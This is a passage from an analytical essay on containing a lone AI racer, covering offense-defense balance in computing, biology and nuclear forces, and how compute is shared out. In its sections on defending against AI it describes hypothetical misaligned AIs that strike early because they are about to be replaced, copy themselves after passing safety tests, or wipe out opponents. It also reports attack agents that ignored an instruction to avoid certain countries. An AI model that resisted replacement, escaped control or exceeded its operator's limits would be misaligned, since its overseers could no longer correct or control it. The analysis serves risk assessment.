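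Changing motives does little against Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. That range spans nearly four orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers makes a difference only if the number needed for devastation lies between the new total and the old one, and that interval is about 8% of the range on a log scale. Motives matter more when the possible attackers are a few powerful states. Bostrom remarks that the safe first strike would be much less worrying if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Offers of a share, and training AIs to be risk-averse, are attempts to change motives in this more promising setting.

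Preventive policing would mean stopping nearly every attempt at mass destruction before it succeeds. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

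Such a system would do little about a racing state, because the state itself would run the surveillance. Stronger control at home might make wars worse, as it did when modern states learned to tax, conscript and spread propaganda effectively. For Type-2a vulnerabilities, Bostrom relies on global governance, which could ban the dangerous use of a technology and inspect every country for violations. But a holdout would refuse to submit, and an authority able to compel it would need the superiority that containment is meant to secure. Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose order would also be enough. A holdout could use this to justify racing, by claiming that its victory would protect the world from the next racer.

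Bostrom briefly acknowledges the dangers of these remedies. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority suppress unpopular ways of life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival state left to show that a better way existed. Even building a surveillance system and keeping it on standby would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". But he also thinks waiting for a clear threat is dangerous, because international agreements can take decades and a new discovery might leave only hours or days to respond.

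### When the defenders also have AI

If several actors have superintelligence and most of their systems are trustworthy, the trustworthy ones might be able to stop a bad one. Steven Byrnes discussed this problem in the 2022 post "What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?" (AGI means artificial general intelligence). "AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world", a later forum post that cites Byrnes, compares what the two sides could do.

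It describes two kinds of attack. An AI in wide use might quietly gather resources and access for a long time before striking. Or an AI no stronger than humanity might attempt a "blitz" early on, perhaps because its developers were about to replace it and it would have no better chance later.

In either case the attacker can break the law. It can hack into servers, steal money to hire people and manipulate anyone who might help. A defensive AI answers to people and companies that must obey the law, so it cannot take over other people's computers or shut down a lawful project on suspicion. Its advantages include legal access to money and workers, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. A coalition of governments could also give its AI police powers, though these would end at the holdout's border.

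The post's "single domain theorem" holds that if offense can win in even one domain, and victory there is sufficient for takeover, the defense fails. This is true almost by definition, so the dispute is over whether any single domain is sufficient. The post suggests that an extremely deadly bioweapon might be. It recommends overlapping defenses, each covering some of the gaps in the others. In an invented example, an AI passes its developer's safety tests and then plants copies of itself in other systems. Network monitoring detects the pattern, and human operators shut the AI down before it can consolidate its position. Overlapping defenses work best against slow attacks like this one, which leave more chances for detection than a blitz does.

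### How small risks add up

Suppose that a holdout can cause ruin in any of five domains, and that the coalition's defense has a 5% chance of failing in each. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Risks also accumulate over time. A 2% risk each year comes to

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

over twenty years. To keep the twenty-year total down to 1%, the coalition would have to hold the yearly risk to about 0.05%.

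*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a similar argument about advanced AI systems. It describes a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI has, or could get, the ability and access it needs to escape human control, so that misalignment or a malfunction would be enough to set off a disaster. In the playbook's map of possible futures, only a small minority of pathways stay safe for as long as the system is in use. This is a judgment about scenarios, and the number of pathways does not show how likely each one is.

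The assumption of independence is doubtful. Defenses in different domains might all fail for the same reason, for example because the holdout's AI is better at everything. The risk of at least one failure is 5% if all five defenses always fail together and 25% if no two ever do, so the figure of 23% is close to the worst case. Correlation lowers that risk but makes it more likely that all five fail at once.

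Within one domain, layers of defense protect less when they tend to miss the same attacks. Three layers that each miss 30% of attacks will together miss only 2.7% if their mistakes are independent, but 30% if the same attacks fool all three. An attacker also benefits from knowing which defense is weak. A holdout that can attack in only one of the five domains, and cannot tell which defense is weak, has a 5% chance of success. If it can probe all five before choosing, its chance rises to 23%.

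The calculation over time can overstate the total risk, because a yearly risk of 2% might reflect uncertainty about how dangerous the world is. Suppose there is a 10% probability that the yearly risk is 20%, and a 90% probability that there is no risk at all. The first year's risk is still 2%, but the risk over twenty years is only about 10%. Better defenses would also lower the total. If the risk starts at 2% and falls by a fifth every year, the total never reaches 10%. The coalition could therefore have fairly good odds of surviving a dangerous transition, provided that its defenses kept improving.

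### Racing with good intentions

A lone racer might want what is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups in which each member cares about the common good and can act alone. In one hypothetical example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and releases the aerosols, which cools the whole planet.

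If each of N actors has an independent chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one will go ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

In the paper's example, the action has a true value of −1 and each actor's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor mistakenly takes the action about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. The most optimistic member decides what happens, even if the group's average judgment is quite accurate. Similarly, the most pessimistic state can block a treaty that requires every signature.

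A state that overestimated the safety of its own AI could start a race in this way, and a coalition member could launch a preventive attack that the others thought unwise. The formula probably overstates the danger when the actors have the same evidence, because they will tend to make the same errors.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that actors in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. The actors can share their evidence, hold a vote or treat being the most optimistic member as a sign of error. One objection is that much progress has come from people who defied their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

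The paper also discusses five nations, four of which agree to respect a majority vote on a risky project. The fifth wants to vote but intends to proceed whatever the result. There is a case for excluding it from the vote, since it would influence the others without accepting the same constraint, but exclusion would not stop it from proceeding. Such rules can prevent coalition members from becoming holdouts by mistake, but they have no effect on an expansionist, who is not trying to serve the common good.

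### Destroying the world and winning it

Bostrom's hypothesis is about devastation, but a lone racer usually wants to win, which is much harder. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that believers in a winnable race expect the leading superpower to be able to neutralize any adversary quickly, with little or no loss to itself, and then keep its lead indefinitely. Its advantage would have to hold even against nuclear deterrents.

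A holdout can cause ruin if just one of the coalition's defenses fails, but to take over safely it has to disable every means of retaliation. If the coalition has five such means, and the holdout has an independent 50% chance of disabling each, it has only a 3% chance of disabling them all. Even at 90% each, the chance is 59%. The assumption of independence is again questionable, because an AI that could defeat one means of retaliation might be able to defeat the rest by the same method.

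A holdout that wants resources gains nothing from ruins, so the threat of retaliation can deter it. Let p be its chance of overpowering the coalition and q the chance that retaliation then destroys everything it has won. If both defeat and retaliation leave it with nothing, a risk-neutral holdout races only if

p(1 − q) > the fraction of total resources it is offered

Suppose p is 80%. If the coalition offers half of all resources, the holdout will hold back when it thinks retaliation is at least 38% likely. If the coalition offers a tenth, the holdout must think retaliation is at least 88% likely. A more generous offer can therefore partly make up for a lower chance of retaliation, and vice versa.

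An attacker that can cause mass destruction might be able to seize power through blackmail. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a hypothetical AI that gains control of a weapon of mass destruction, fires it once and threatens to fire again unless humanity obeys. A state would struggle to make this threat credible, because carrying it out would destroy what it was demanding and invite retaliation.

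Deterrence fails against someone who wants ruin for its own sake, even if, as Bostrom points out, every such attacker is certain to be caught. An expansionist does not want ruins, but if it regards anything short of dominance as defeat, the threat of retaliation will deter it only if it sees no hope of success. A misaligned AI could be even harder to deter, because it might not need a working society or even a habitable planet. Killing everyone who could oppose it might then be a way to win. It would still need electricity, chips and machines to maintain them, so the coalition could threaten those until the AI had secure supplies of its own.

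### Doubts about the argument

In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups. He had seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or other threats. The post quotes Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons by an index of theoretical lethality and found the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons about equal per dollar. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

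A steady trend is only limited reassurance because a single invention could break it. The cost of building a weapon is a poor guide to the cost of stealing one, and a thief who steals an AI model can copy it almost for free. Hanson's point also applies more to the easy bomb than to a racing state. Sandberg found that the lethality of the most powerful weapons, not divided by cost, rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb.

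Hanson also worried that extreme cases make bad policy, because disasters from too much governance are as easy to imagine as disasters from too little, and the two are hard to weigh against each other. Bostrom does not try to weigh them. He says only that the hypothesis is a reason for stronger policing and governance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

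The argument also assumes that someone would want to devastate civilization. Bostrom argues that among billions of people, some will be willing to do almost anything, and notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the number of such people is not fixed. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who comes to despise humanity after Red Guards kill her father, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism creates many people like her, so surveillance meant to stop them could produce more.

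If one attacker is enough, reducing the number of attackers may not prevent disaster, but Ćirković argues that it would still delay it. This argument is stronger for AI races, where there are few possible holdouts. A coalition that ruled harshly might frighten a reluctant member into racing.

Many liberals would consider a global surveillance state a catastrophic risk in itself. Governments have killed vast numbers of their own citizens, and one with no foreign rivals would be harder to resist or escape. Its rulers might use their power to enrich themselves or develop dangerous weapons to keep control. Bostrom acknowledges the risk of tyranny and suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system could operate, and showing officials only the information they needed. He adds that a system built carefully in calm times might forestall a harsher one built in a panic.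 These replies are weak on how citizens would take such powers back once a government had them.

Liberals also argue that faster progress could bring protective inventions, such as better vaccines against an engineered virus, without any surveillance. This would work for some threats, but an invention protects people only after it reaches them. An attacker might need to release a virus only once, while defenders would have to get the vaccine to billions of people.

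The case for watching everyone is much weaker for AI races than for the easy bomb, whose ingredients are in every home. As long as a bid for dominance requires large data centers and specialized chips, the coalition can monitor those and leave most people alone. If superintelligence became cheap enough to build in a garage, the coalition would have to make the choice Bostrom describes between universal surveillance and a high risk of ruin.

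## What AI is doing to attack and defense in computing, biology and nuclear forces

The coalition has to defend several kinds of target at once, and a holdout can choose among them. In computing, attackers and defenders already use AI, so researchers can analyze data from real incidents. In biology and nuclear forces, the evidence is mostly argument about what AI might make possible.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

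An attacker needs one usable flaw in a computer system's software to break in. The defender has to find the flaws in all of the software, write a fix (a patch) for each and install it on every machine. AI can help both sides find flaws faster.

The best evidence on how early access to AI affects defenders comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic let a group of large American organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, use Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any available to the public at the time. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese and Russian firms from its models. Mosk (2026) used this exclusion as a natural experiment in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, comparing 13 firms that had access with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026.

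Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact ones. The number of flaws found by their own staff rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32. Disclosures of flaws that had waited more than three months did not rise, so the firms were not just clearing out old reports. Repairs did not slow down either. Repair times recorded by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software makers, rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

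These repair times cover only flaws that were fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimates imply about 470 additional disclosures a month, and at that pace disclosing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months. The two counts don't cover exactly the same flaws, but the gap suggests that finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them.

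It is less clear whether any of this prevented attacks. The share of the firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. A comparison with 26 large firms outside China showed a similar fall over three months, but no change in the number of exploited flaws. The share fell because AI found many additional flaws that attackers were not using. If defenders were getting to flaws first, the number of attacks should eventually fall too. Mosk thinks six months may be too short to see this, since attackers had prepared many of their exploits before the project began. The numbers are also too small to rule out a moderate change in attacks either way, though they do rule out a doubling.

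Some of the benefit seems to have spread to other firms. Independent researchers earn bounties by reporting flaws. After the launch, those who had worked only on the code of firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

### From patch to attack

A patch protects only the machines that install it, and Mosk's data do not show how many did. Attackers can also learn from it where the flaw was. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google has found an AI tool built to analyze patches and turn them into exploits. Attackers may not even need a patch. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, before any public patch existed. Open-source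 projects often tell only a few trusted people about a flaw while they write the fix, which becomes risky if attackers can find the flaw from a rumor.

Attackers now move much faster than most defenders. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation*, the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 53 days in 2024 to about eight hours in 2026. Citing Verizon's annual data breach report, it puts the median time to fix flaws that attackers are known to use at 43 days, and the share of organizations that fully patch them at 26%, down from 38%. If organizations patched at a steady rate and were half done after 43 days, 99.5% of the vulnerable systems would still be unpatched after eight hours.

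The eight-hour average covers only flaws that attackers exploit, so the comparison is less bleak than it looks. In Mosk's data, attackers exploited about 1% of flaws within three months of disclosure. A defender that could predict which flaws attackers would exploit could fix those first.

One attack in 2026 shows what a single person can now do with AI agents. On August 31, an operator set a few hundred agents to attack a print-management program used in schools and offices. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, describe how the agents built a test laboratory, wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into a first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. The operator used a cheap model whose weights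 anyone can download. The agents also ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries, so the operator did not fully control them.

The campaign began less than a week after the flaws became public, while the median fix takes 43 days, so even a coalition member that patches at an average speed could have been a victim. We can't tell from this campaign how the same agents would have done against a well-defended government network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written before these events, judged that AI had mostly made existing attacks faster and larger, and that its effect on their frequency was unknown because a rise in recorded attacks might partly reflect better detection.

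Faster discovery can even hurt defenders if repairs do not keep up. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company's repair work as a queue. In the simplest kind of queue, a team that can fix μ flaws a month and receives λ of them takes an average of

1 / (μ − λ)

months to deal with each one. A team that can fix 100 a month needs about 14 hours per flaw if 50 arrive, three days if 90 arrive and a month if 99 arrive. If more than 100 arrive, the backlog grows without limit. The paper recommends more repair capacity, priority for flaws that attackers are likely to use and fewer connections between systems. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds a growing population of attackers and finds that faster repair is not enough by itself either, because slow discovery then becomes the bottleneck.

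Francis deSouza, who runs Google's security products, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once developers use AI to check it as they write. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), he also warns of a "critical window of risk" before then. Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted this pattern, in which attackers benefit first and defenders benefit later. The 2026 evidence fits the early part of the pattern better than the later part.

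Project Glasswing suggests that a coalition might shorten this period by giving its own defenders the best AI some months before anyone else gets it. But this arrangement depends on the supplier's goodwill. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that a country can lose access to frontier AI through high prices or another state's export decision, while its adversaries keep using such AI to attack it. Coalition members that fear being cut off have a reason to build their own models, which would increase the number of actors able to race.

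### When the flaw is in the mathematics

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, is harder to repair than an ordinary program. If a method turns out to be weak, every system that relies on it has to switch to another. Switching does not protect messages that an attacker has already recorded, some of which could still be damaging if decrypted a decade later (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

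In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found one way to make it easier to forge 1024-bit RSA signatures and another to make it easier to factor the keys. RSA is a common cryptographic method that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and 1024 bits is an old key size. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, so the danger is to systems that still use 1024-bit keys.

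Later that month, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal version of its Claude model had found a quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The attack's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n measures the problem's size. That is far slower than the exponential growth cryptographers want, so in theory enlarging n adds much less security than they had believed.

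The attack is not yet practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, estimated that it would need far more than 2^1000 operations against the smallest keys in the American standards. The group expects the attack to improve, and recommends systems that let users quickly switch methods. Anthropic had shown the results to several of its members two weeks before publication. Anthropic's search found a weakness, but three of the company's four papers supported the security of lattice systems, which gave defenders better grounds for trusting what was left.

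On December 2, a US government announcement referred to more worrying discoveries. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose, and they are withholding their methods. The new post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier schedule.

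This is close to the best case for the coalition, since the finders were on the defenders' side and kept quiet while others prepared. But if two companies could make such discoveries within the same few months, a holdout with similar AI could make them too, and would have strong reasons to keep them secret. Early disclosure to one government also requires some trust within the coalition, because that government could use the weaknesses to spy on its partners until they switch.

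### Biology

Defenders against disease have a harder task than defenders of software, because they cannot send a vaccine over the internet. Biological attacks are also too rare to produce statistics like Mosk's. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon writes that if AI let anybody make a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He worries somewhat less about states, because they can deter one another and would have to keep their own people from getting sick. That restraint should also apply to a human holdout, who wants to rule a functioning world.

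How much AI adds to the danger is unsettled. A 2025 review by Nicole Wheeler, which Fearon cites, found that experts disagree on whether designing an effective pandemic pathogen is feasible. Fearon suggests that groups with the necessary knowledge have struggled with production and delivery, which are hard on a large scale and easier for the authorities to detect. Tests of how much AI helps novices with laboratory tasks therefore measure only part of the risk. These obstacles would matter less for a pathogen that spreads by itself.

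Defenders can act at several stages. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders and refuse dangerous ones, but this works only if nearly all of them do it, since an attacker can look for one that does not. Monitoring for new diseases gives defenders more time to respond. If cases double every three days, detecting an outbreak a month earlier means facing about a thousandth as many cases.

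Masks and air filters have the advantage of working against a disease nobody has identified. If each infected person would normally infect R others, an outbreak shrinks once defenders prevent more than

1 − 1/R

of infections. They would have to prevent two thirds of them at R = 3 and 90% at R = 10. Combinations of imperfect measures can achieve this. At R = 3, two measures that each halve transmission would bring the number down to 0.75.

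AI could speed up vaccine design, but factories would still have to make the vaccines and health workers would have to deliver them. Much of the protection therefore has to be in place before an attack. Stockpiles of equipment are a good investment for a coalition because they threaten nobody and would be just as useful in a natural pandemic.

### Hidden missiles and leak-proof shields

Nuclear weapons may limit how much an actor can gain by winning an AI race. A state that has them can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so it can deter a far stronger invader. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet is quite secure against invasion. Such a state needs a secure second-strike force, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate.

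To escape retaliation, a holdout would have to destroy nearly all of these weapons at once or build a shield that stops nearly every missile. Fearon doubts that AI will make either possible. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, missile trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people or machines would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse against the real target. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer.

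The defender can also make the task harder by using decoys and choosing routes at random, which even a superintelligence could not predict. If AI made missile submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could keep theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A cyberattack on the command system would probably work only temporarily, and separating the system more strictly from outside networks would make an attack less likely to succeed.

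A missile shield has similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys cost much less than the missiles they imitate. Even a perfect shield would not stop weapons delivered by other means, such as underwater drones or smuggling. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defense.

Others, including Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, expect AI to change warfare more fundamentally than nuclear weapons did. Fearon, who quotes Drexel, objects that if we credit AI with any ability that physics allows, every threat becomes possible and no policy makes sense. That includes racing, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, but doubts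 that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

A more modest version of the opposing view, in which a holdout combines a disarming strike with a shield, is harder to dismiss. Fearon treats the two separately, but a holdout that could use both would need neither to be nearly perfect. The table gives the average number of warheads that get through the shield if the coalition starts with 500 and fires all that survive the strike.

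| First strike destroys | No shield | Shield stops 90% | Shield stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| 90% | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 98% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

If each warhead's fate is independent, an average of one arriving means a 63% chance that at least one does. Most governments would find that unacceptable. A risk-neutral holdout might accept it for control of the world, especially if it expected to lose one city and keep the rest. Countermeasures could move the coalition back up the table, but they take time, and Fearon admits that how long would depend on politics and organization. If the holdout's AI improved faster than the coalition could hide its weapons, the coalition's deterrent might be dangerously weak until its countermeasures caught up.

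Attitudes to risk also affect who wins a nuclear crisis. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, won by the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. A risk-averse coalition would be at a disadvantage in such a crisis unless it cared more about the outcome than the holdout did, as it might if the alternative was permanent subjection.

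Nuclear deterrence would also protect a nuclear-armed holdout. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has been unable to stop it from developing nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, the coalition's nuclear members have less to fear from losing the race, but they cannot end the race by invading such a holdout. Members without nuclear weapons would need a promise of protection from those that have them. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is about to neutralize its deterrent.

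### Drones and conventional war

Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russia, so the same technology can serve either an attacker or a defender. Two wars are too few to separate the effect of drones from that of money, training and allies.

Fearon guesses that AI will favor defense once several states have it. An attacker has to cross open ground to take territory, which better surveillance and targeting make more dangerous. A surprise attack can still bypass a strong front, as when Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Hacking may discourage attacks, because commanders have a reason to wait if they can't be sure their own systems work.

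All of this changes if only one side has the best AI. A holdout that could find every intruder in its own systems and disable the coalition's communications might win conventional battles quickly. But it would still have to turn its AI's designs into factories, weapons and trained forces, which would take time and give the coalition some warning.

### Can well-placed AI stop any attack?

Drexler is more optimistic about defense in general. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he holds that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". He argues that even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic once it had begun, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism.

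Drexler calls his claim a truism, and it nearly is, because if an attack succeeded, somebody could always say that the defenders' AI had been in the wrong place. The claim helps in practice only if the defenders can get their AI into the right place. Monitoring gene synthesis everywhere would include the holdout's laboratories, and a state that rejects the settlement is unlikely to let inspectors in. Drexler acknowledges that the ability to intervene everywhere suggests a dystopia, and thinks that advanced AI will have to help govern how people use such power.

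Drexler makes a more specific proposal for ending the security dilemma. AI could design weapons with precise built-in limits, along with ways for rivals to verify those limits without learning each other's secrets. States could then protect themselves without threatening anyone, which is the safest of the situations Jervis described. Drexler thinks governments race partly because they believe such stability is technically impossible, even though they assume superintelligence could do almost anything else.

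He illustrates the choice with invented payoffs. If both sides cooperate, each gets 95. If one dominates, it gets 100 and the loser gets −100. By the test for racing given earlier, an actor with these values would race only if its chance of winning exceeded

[95 − (−100)] / [100 − (−100)] = 97.5%

Much depends on valuing a secure share at 95. An actor that valued it at only 50 would race if its chance of winning were above 75%. Drexler admits in a footnote that the small gap between 95 and 100 considers only material welfare, and may undervalue the joy of crushing an adversary or recovering sacred national soil. A holdout is likely to care about such things.

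Verification is also a problem. A drone that cannot fly far is visibly defensive, but the AI and factories that made it could make other weapons. Drexler sees this as an advantage, because states could convert what they had built for an arms race into defenses instead of writing it off. Presumably, they could also convert defensive production to offense. Inspectors would have to monitor the capacity to make weapons as well as the weapons, and know how quickly a state could switch.

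His proposal would be useful even if a holdout refused it. He suggests that a state that understood mutual security and still rejected it would be signaling hostile intent. The coalition could then prepare before the holdout gained a lead. Refusal would not prove hostility, though, since a frightened state might refuse because it did not trust the inspectors.

### Defenders who obey the law

The earlier worry about a world with many AIs was that defenders obey the law while attackers do not, and that attackers might need to win in only one domain. The evidence from computing partly supports this worry. The agents in the print-server campaign broke into hundreds of organizations, while a defender who knew about the flaws generally had no right to enter those servers and fix them. But the law also helped defenders. The Glasswing firms had their own source code, a better model than the public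 could get, and outside researchers who reported flaws to them for payment.

Wider legal powers for defensive AI would help little against a racing state, because that state makes its own laws. An army could use its AI abroad, but that might start a war.

A human holdout also probably could not take over by winning in just one of these domains. Hacking gives control only over what computers control, and states keep their nuclear command systems largely separate from outside networks. A pandemic could kill vast numbers of people, but it would also threaten the attacker's own population and not disarm the survivors. A misaligned AI would have less reason to avoid starting a pandemic, since disease cannot infect it.

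### Has the balance been stable?

In "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes", Maxwell Tabarrok argued that new weapons have rarely changed the balance for long, so AI might not either. He cited estimates that the share of the world's population killed in wars varies greatly from year to year but shows no long-run trend, despite enormous changes in weapons. One possible reason is that rivals copy one another, so whoever invents a weapon soon needs a defense against it.

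Cullen O'Keefe's response, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, agreed that the question was important and neglected. But he argued that deaths are a poor measure of the balance, because strong defense can make wars longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. He thought territory might be a better measure. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than the four largest political units could have held 100,000 years ago. This may point to a long-run advantage for attackers, though states have also grown through better administration and transport.

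O'Keefe also observed that the worst wars have become deadlier. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several did in each century afterward. One reader suggested that this may be because wars have become larger and more synchronized. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population by the reader's figure, but it hardly affected the global death rate because it involved only one country, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. The rise may therefore not be evidence that weapons have outpaced defenses.

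His objection that matters most for containment is that an attacker may need only a temporary advantage. Many states have conquered or destroyed others with weapons that later spread, which came too late to help the victims. An attacker who expects to lose its advantage also has a reason to attack quickly. Even if Tabarrok's evidence is correct about the average over centuries, it could be a poor guide to the few months after a holdout's breakthrough.

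O'Keefe adds that an AI might not have to fear the weapons it invents. If it no longer needed human labor, it could make the air unbreathable without much danger to itself, and copying the weapon would not help the humans. This reasoning does not apply to a human holdout, which also needs breathable air. If a racing state invented a new weapon, the coalition could restore the balance by copying it, provided the coalition learned how the weapon worked while it still had the means to build one.

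## Whether the coalition's pooled AI capability stays ahead

To copy a holdout's new weapon, the coalition needs AI good enough to work out how the holdout built it. Whether it has such AI depends heavily on compute, the processing power used to train and run models. An actor with more compute can train larger models, test more ideas and run more copies of its models.

### Who has the compute

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, draws on customs records and reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Companies' share of AI supercomputing rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so governments that wanted to pool compute would mostly be pooling hardware that companies run.

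When chips are counted by owner, five American companies had over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about 25%, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. Including the smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to about 8%.

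Owners of AI compute also rent out much of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together were probably using less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as choosing which posts people see on Instagram.

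The table shows how much compute everyone else would have if one actor refused to settle. It assigns compute to countries by location, to Google by ownership and to OpenAI by use, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Holdout | Its share | Everyone else's share | Coalition's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 28% | 0.4 to 1 |
| Google | 25% | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| OpenAI | 10–15% | 85–90% | 6 to 1 or more |
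| China | 10% | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| A state with 1% | 1% | 99% | 99 to 1 |

Any coalition that includes the whole United States has a majority of compute, and no coalition without it does. This may not change soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15%, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%, which leaves 69% for the United States.

If the United States were the holdout, the others could not contain it by having better AI. In the contest function used earlier, with attack and defense evenly matched, a side with 72% of the resources wins 72% of the time. At those odds, a log-utility holdout offered half the world's resources would still settle, but a risk-neutral one would race. The exact figure means little because compute is not the same as fighting strength, but the others would have to rely on nuclear deterrence, a generous offer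 and withholding the foreign supplies that the American chip industry needs.

A Chinese holdout would face much worse odds, provided the coalition worked together. If China put all its compute into a single project, that project would have roughly as much as OpenAI uses. A coalition whose companies were still competing might have several projects of about that size, but none nine times as large. China would struggle to concentrate its chips this way, though. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

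A company is much harder to stop if it owns its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, so the companies that own those chips could cut off their access. Google could not be stopped that way, although a government could still use the police to shut it down. If all of Google's chips were in the United States, the rest of the country would have 47% of the world's compute and would need allies to make up a majority. The companies that rent are also growing fast. Epoch AI gives a deliberately naive example in which the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five.

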